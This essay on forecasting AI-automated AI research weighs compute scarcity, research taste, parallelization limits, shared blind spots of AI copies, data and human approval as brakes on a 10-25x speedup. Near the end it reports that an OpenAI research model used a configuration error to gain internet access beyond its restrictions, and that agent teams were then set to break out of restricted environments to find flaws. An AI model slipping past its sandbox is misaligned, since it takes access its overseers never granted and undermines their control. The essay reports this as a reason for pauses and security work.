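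Most of that gain came from switching to transformers and from better balancing the size of a model against the amount of training data. Both changes help more as models grow, so some of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may have come from using a few old ideas in ever larger training runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't make progress that way, however good its researchers were.

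This weakens Davidson's point about the past ten years. Progress may have stayed fast despite fewer near-frontier experiments because training runs were growing, not because small experiments were good enough. It also affects whether progress would keep accelerating. Chan, Winter and colleagues report estimates that doubling research effort would multiply software efficiency by about $2^{1.2}$ to $2^{1.9}$, and an exponent above 1 means progress would accelerate once AIs do all the research. They warn that these estimates are probably too high for a period when computing power grows little, because they include gains that came from scale rather than research effort.

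An idea can also give different results on large models than on small ones. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas only work at large scale. Ho mentions two, training on human feedback and training models to reason. The latter would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, and an AI researcher limited to such models might have dismissed both.

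But small experiments can still be informative. In the study of transformers, the transformer was already ahead at the smallest of the sizes above, and a researcher who compared the two sizes would have seen its advantage growing. Researchers already use trends like this to predict how larger models will perform, and Chan, Winter and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve these predictions.

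Ho has doubts about the study as well. Its largest experiments used $10^{18}$ operations, so the figure of 20,000 requires extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Its findings also don't account for why models kept improving over the past year even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation, and AIs might be able to improve data without many more chips.

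Ho and Davidson disagree less than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could provide a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, gives about a 15% chance of a similar amount of progress. Neither figure is a forecast of the speedup at the moment of full automation, which could be large even if progress soon slowed.

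### Can research taste make up for scarce chips?

Greenblatt has claimed, extrapolating from a guess that the best researchers at an AI company get 10 times as much from the same computing power as the median ones, that much better research taste could make a fixed supply of computing power over 100 times as useful. If he is right, this matters more than the exact value of $\rho$. In the CES formula, making each chip 100 times as useful has the same effect as 100 times as many chips, so the ceiling at $\rho=-0.2$ would rise from 32 to 3,200.

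The figure of 100 comes from multiplying two gaps of 10, one between the median researcher and the best, and one between the best researcher and the AI. The result depends heavily on the size of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the gap at about 4, and two gaps of that size multiply to only 16. An AI would need to be more than three such gaps above the median to reach 100.

Avoiding bad experiments can also save only a limited amount of chip time. A company could get the same results from a hundredth of the chip time this way only if it now wastes at least 99% of it. Otherwise, the AIs would have to find ideas much more valuable than the ones people test now. That may be possible, since a few discoveries such as the transformer were worth far more than most others, but the gap between today's researchers is weak evidence that AIs could find such ideas.

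TasteVal is the best direct measurement because Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as a multiplier on experiment compute, the same quantity as in Greenblatt's claim. If the leading model's multiplier of 2.3 kept doubling every three months, it would reach 100 in about 16 months.

That trend seems unlikely to continue for so long on the same tasks. A multiplier of 100 means matching an expert's 40-hour result in 24 minutes of chip time, which leaves time for very few experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also caution that a multiplier of 2 means getting the result in half the time on the same hardware, not in the same time on half the hardware, because the models ran one experiment at a time.

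TasteVal's scale is also tiny. A company with 10 million chips uses 40 chip-hours in about a hundredth of a second. TasteVal can show that an AI chooses small experiments well, but not that the results would hold for a model millions of times larger.

*MLS-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing that skill. It gave five AI agents a limited budget of training compute and let them decide how to divide it among experiments of different sizes. Most did worse than in the standard version of the test, even though they had more options. GPT-5.4, the only one to improve, used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used much of its own and did worse. The TasteVal results suggest that newer models may be better at this, but in May 2026 agents were still poor at choosing small experiments that would be informative about larger ones.

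The first superhuman AI researchers need only match the best person, so it is safer to assume a gain much smaller than 100. If the gap between the best and the median researcher is 4, and a company already has some excellent researchers, better taste might make its chips about twice as useful. With 900 times the labour and $\rho=-0.2$, the speedup is then about 18 if labour and computing power have equal weights, or about 8 if computing power has a weight of two-thirds.

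These figures are a little optimistic because they treat 30 times as many workers as equivalent to workers who are 30 times as fast. So limited computing power doesn't rule out a speedup of 10 to 25 times, but it makes the lower end more likely. If progress depends on near-frontier experiments, even 10 times is too high.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then compare the teams' progress. This would avoid the main problem with historical data, which is that staff, chips and model size all grew together. The experiment would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice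 as much computing power, or both.

The survey would help to estimate the weights, but it would be little help in estimating the ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast if $\rho$ is −1, 1.40 times if it is −0.2 and 1.41 times if it is 0. No manager could reliably tell these speedups apart, although the corresponding ceilings are 2, 32 and infinity. With 30 times the labour, the speedups are 1.9, 4.1 and 5.5, and an experiment might be able to distinguish them. AI labour makes such an experiment feasible, because a company can give one team 30 times as many agents as another without hiring anyone.

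A short experiment could make the bottleneck look worse than it is. If Jones is right that organisations need time to adapt, a team that suddenly received 30 times as many agents would do badly in its first week.

Researchers also need to know whether discoveries from small experiments work in large models. Ho suggests using much larger training runs to repeat experiments like Gundlach's, which remove one improvement at a time. A company could take the improvements its AIs found using small models, predict how much each would help a model 1,000 times larger, and then train that model to check. If the predictions were accurate, near-frontier experiments would matter less, and high-ceiling estimates would be more believable. But only a few companies could run the test at the largest scale, and they would have to divert chips from other research.

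## Check for limits other than skill and computing power

A company with AIs that outperform the best researchers and plenty of chips for their experiments could still have to wait. Some steps can't begin until others finish, and copies of one AI may all miss the same idea. The company may also need data that exists only elsewhere, or people to approve the work or do it by hand.

### Steps that can't happen at the same time

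A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make at least twice as many cars by doing the same things twice. Research doesn't work like this, because a second team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing. Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

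Standard economic models allow for some wasted effort, so doubling the number of researchers need not double the pace of progress. But the models assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which Trammell finds implausible. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers it hires. The engineers have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and probably repeat this several times.

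He therefore adds a ceiling. Let $R$ be the research effort a company has, and $P$ the most it can use at once, given its methods for dividing up work, sharing results and putting the pieces together. The effort that counts is the smaller of the two:

$$E=\min(R,P)$$

If a company has 30,000 AI researchers but can find separate useful work for only 10,000, the other 20,000 add nothing until that limit rises. If $P$ rises at least as fast as $R$, the limit never matters. If $P$ rises more slowly, progress can still accelerate, but less quickly. If $P$ rises only fast enough to keep growth steady, automation may speed research up without making it accelerate indefinitely.

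A calculation by Chan, Winter and colleagues gives an idea of how much this could matter. They write $A$ for the quality of the software and assume that

$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

where $\beta$ represents how quickly ideas get harder to find and $\lambda$ how strongly progress responds to effort. Averages of historical estimates put $\beta$ at 1.01 and $\lambda$ at 1.40. If effort grows in proportion to software quality, and the first doubling of quality takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. Now suppose that Trammell's ceiling limits effort from the start and rises by only 0.85% for each 1% improvement in software. By the same formula, the tenfold acceleration takes almost three years. Below about 0.72%, progress doesn't accelerate at all.

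Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

Communication is one reason to expect a ceiling. Under Brooks's law, the amount of communication grows with the square of a team's size, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends this law to teams of people and AIs. A staff of 1,000 has about 500,000 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a group of 30,000 agents has about 450 million pairs. But AIs may be much easier to coordinate than people. As Trammell notes, a new copy of an AI can start with everything another copy knows and can read shared code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks the switch from people to AIs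 could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once.

The ceiling also applies to the number of researchers, not to how fast each one thinks. Greenblatt pointed out in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that faster AIs speed up even work that extra copies can't share. At worst, the ceiling would leave the company with 30 times the labour instead of 900 times. In the formula for scarce chips, with equal weights and $\rho=-0.2$, that would cut the speedup from about 10 to about 4. The ceiling matters more under the December 2025 definition, which doesn't require the AIs to be faster than people. Trammell himself adds that AIs could improve their research taste much more quickly than people can, which would speed up research without adding workers.

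Faster thinking can't shorten a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) discusses many problems of this kind, including predicting how some physical systems behave. Training a model is also partly such a calculation. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but beyond some point they don't make a single experiment finish sooner. This is another reason to doubt the estimate of 5 for superhuman coders, because its largest factor, flexible prioritization, helps most when extra chips can shorten an experiment.

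Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues. A company that needed such a run for every new generation of AI could produce at most four generations a year, although each might be a bigger improvement than the last. It could wait less by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but nobody knows how much either would help. A superhuman AI researcher would therefore speed up research where thinking is the slow step, but long calculations would still limit progress unless the AI found shorter ones.

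### Copies with the same blind spots

Kokotajlo and Lifland cut one of their estimates by about half because the AIs would mostly be copies of each other. Trammell agrees that sameness severely limits today's AIs. Even if every copy of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, the copies would all have the same biases. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

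Suppose a discovery depends on an unusual idea that each good researcher has a 10% chance of considering. If 30 researchers think independently, the chance that at least one of them considers it is 96%. If 30 copies of one AI researcher either all consider it or all overlook it, the chance is still 10%. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, since their answers vary and a company can give them different instructions.

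Giving copies different instructions can at least stop them from duplicating work. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on research into computer chips, warns that separate projects risk rediscovering the same innovations, and recommends combining different approaches to the same problem. Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. An AI that hands out assignments can't assign an idea it would never think of, and a copy that checks another copy's work may miss the same mistakes the other copy missed.

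Trammell expects companies to solve this eventually. Artificial neural networks are far easier to change than brains, so extra training and continued learning on the job could make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size. For example, a company might train some copies mainly on physics and others mainly on neuroscience. That seems plausible, but the copies would have to differ in ways that lead to useful ideas, and the company would have to run experiments to check whether they did. Using several existing models may not be enough, since the different models in Kanke's study produced similar ideas.

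Being a better researcher therefore doesn't remove this limit, though an AI that was good at training other AIs could ease it. How a forecaster should account for the limit depends on how the milestone is defined. The April 2025 definition requires each agent to outperform the best individual researcher. Because 30,000 copies of one brilliant researcher could meet it and still miss ideas that a varied staff would find, a forecaster who uses it should reduce the speedup. The December definition compares the AI's research taste with that of an entire staff, so copies that missed too many ideas wouldn't meet it, and their sameness would delay the milestone instead of reducing the speedup.

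### Data that the company doesn't have

AI has improved partly by learning from huge amounts of text that people wrote. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for data would slow automated AI research but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

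The quantity of data is the smallest problem. Better algorithms can learn more from the data a company already has, and the company can reuse that data in many experiments.

Data quality is harder to improve, because companies now do it mostly by using what people already know. They filter out bad text, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build exercises in which an AI has to recreate software that people wrote. Once AIs are better than the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, either by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Forethought expects this to slow every stage by roughly the same proportion. If three successive improvements would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, so progress still accelerates.

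But that result depends on the penalty staying the same. If good data became harder to produce as AIs moved further beyond human knowledge, and the penalties were 50%, 100% and 170%, the three improvements would take 15, 16 and 17 months. Forethought notes that data has already come close to the level of human experts in many areas, plausibly without slowing progress there. This is some evidence that the penalty is small near the human level, but little evidence about its size far above that level.

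AIs understand today's methods partly because people have written so much about them. Transformers, for example, appear in a vast number of the tutorials and programs AIs were trained on. If AIs invent a replacement for transformers, no such material will exist, and today's AIs need many more examples than people do to learn something new. Forethought calls this problem the paradigm tax. A company could address it by having AIs write large numbers of varied examples, or by developing AIs that need fewer examples.

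The paradigm tax could undermine Greenblatt's argument, because an AI might outperform people at every research task when it was new, then fall behind them at some tasks once its own discoveries had changed the field. Those tasks would need people again. However, Greenblatt expects AIs to learn from limited experience as well as people do, and the tax would be small for such an AI. Forethought expects the problem to arise earlier, when a company's AIs working alone first make as much progress as its human researchers would alone. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the whole period of accelerating software progress more than twice as long.

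Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is much more pessimistic about work outside AI research. He argues that AIs become good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs they have nothing to practise on. The internet contains an enormous amount of code, but for most other work it contains descriptions and advice rather than examples, so an AI that could learn from fewer examples would still have none to learn from. Reed compares learning from descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

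He also doubts that AIs could simulate the missing experience. An isolated AI has no way to tell whether its simulated customers behave like real ones, and some information about what people want doesn't exist until they make a choice. Scores can mislead even in coding, where Reed reports that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. He named his essay after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

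Forethought answers this kind of objection by distinguishing a trained AI from the method that trained it. An AI trained on chess can't play Go, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. If AIs invented a method that learned as efficiently as people do, it could learn a job from about as much experience as a person needs. A thousand people who recorded their work for four months would supply more than 300 years of experience. Reed had already objected that AIs couldn't develop or evaluate such a method without a varied set of real problems. Forethought thinks digital tasks are varied enough for most of the testing. For instance, a method developed on coding and mathematics could be tested on a video game and then on a government's IT system.

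These positions conflict less over AI research than over other kinds of work. An AI company can test its AI researchers on real AI research every day, so Reed's argument gives little reason to doubt that they could speed up that research 10 to 25 times. It gives much more reason to doubt that the research would soon produce an AI vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task, the last milestone in *AI 2027*. A better AI could design a more informative medical trial or sales campaign, but it would still have to wait for patients or customers to respond.

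### Work that needs hands

Greenblatt's argument excludes physical tasks, but AI research still depends on people who build data centres and keep the chips running. A better AI researcher can plan this work but can't do it without robots.

How much this slows research depends on the job. New chips and data centres take years to build, but that doesn't affect a forecast of software progress on a fixed supply of chips. Repairs are more urgent, but the number needed depends on how many chips a company has and how hard it runs them, not on how fast its researchers think. If technicians can keep 98% of the chips working today, they can probably keep about 98% working when research goes 20 times as fast. The company would then lose about 2% of its computing power and keep most of its speedup.

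Installation would matter more if the AIs' discoveries required different hardware. If a new training method needed chips to be connected differently, and technicians took six weeks to rewire the data centre, the AIs would have to use the old method for those six weeks. It isn't clear how often AI research would need such changes.

### Permission to go ahead

Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that biologists wait many months for approval to study human subjects, animals or dangerous germs. Even the most skilled laboratory can't skip this wait. AI research has had fewer such delays, apart from code review, but in 2026 two leading companies halted some of their most important work.

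In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now intends to train the models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

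Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Although no incident preceded the delay, Amodei wanted at least six more weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the lost time, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

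Both companies could have continued but chose to pause. More capable AI wouldn't remove this limit and might make pauses more common, since OpenAI paused because a model had found a way past a restriction. AI can speed up the work done during a pause, as OpenAI's agents did by finding security flaws, but somebody still has to decide whether the result is safe enough. METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

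An occasional pause would barely reduce a large speedup. A company that worked 20 times as fast as normal for 46 weeks and then stopped for six would still average almost 18 times the normal speed over the year. Pausing after every major advance would slow it much more. If each advance normally took a year, it would take 2.6 weeks at 20 times the normal speed. Adding a six-week review after each one would bring the total to 8.6 weeks, and the company would average only about 6 times the normal speed.

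Some proposals would tie reviews to new models in this way. According to UA.News, Amodei wants a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Hours after his announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, which would cap the pace regardless of what the AIs could do.

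AIs could speed up research by an estimated 10 to 25 times if a company let them work without interruption. To turn that estimate into a date, a forecaster also has to predict how often companies or governments would stop them, and whether competitors would stop too. OpenAI had already resumed training when Anthropic delayed its next model.

| Limit | What would show that it is slowing research | Who thinks it does or would |
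|---|---|---|
| Steps that can't happen at the same time | Adding agents to a fixed problem stops helping, or long training runs hold up the next model | Trammell thinks it could once AI researchers multiply; Chan, Winter and colleagues say direct evidence on long training runs is lacking |
| Copies with the same blind spots | A varied team regularly finds improvements that the same number of equally skilled copies miss | Trammell, for today's models; Kokotajlo and Lifland, in their estimate for 2027 |
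| Data for AI research | AIs do much worse with methods they invented than with methods people have written about | Forethought, as a delay that doesn't prevent acceleration |
| Data from other fields | Scores on a company's own tests rise, but results in real use don't | Reed |
| Physical work | Experiments are ready to run, but chips sit idle until technicians repair or install something | roottwo raises it without estimating its size; Greenblatt sets it aside |
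| Human approval | AIs could continue, but the work stops until people allow it | OpenAI and Anthropic, which both held back training in 2026 |
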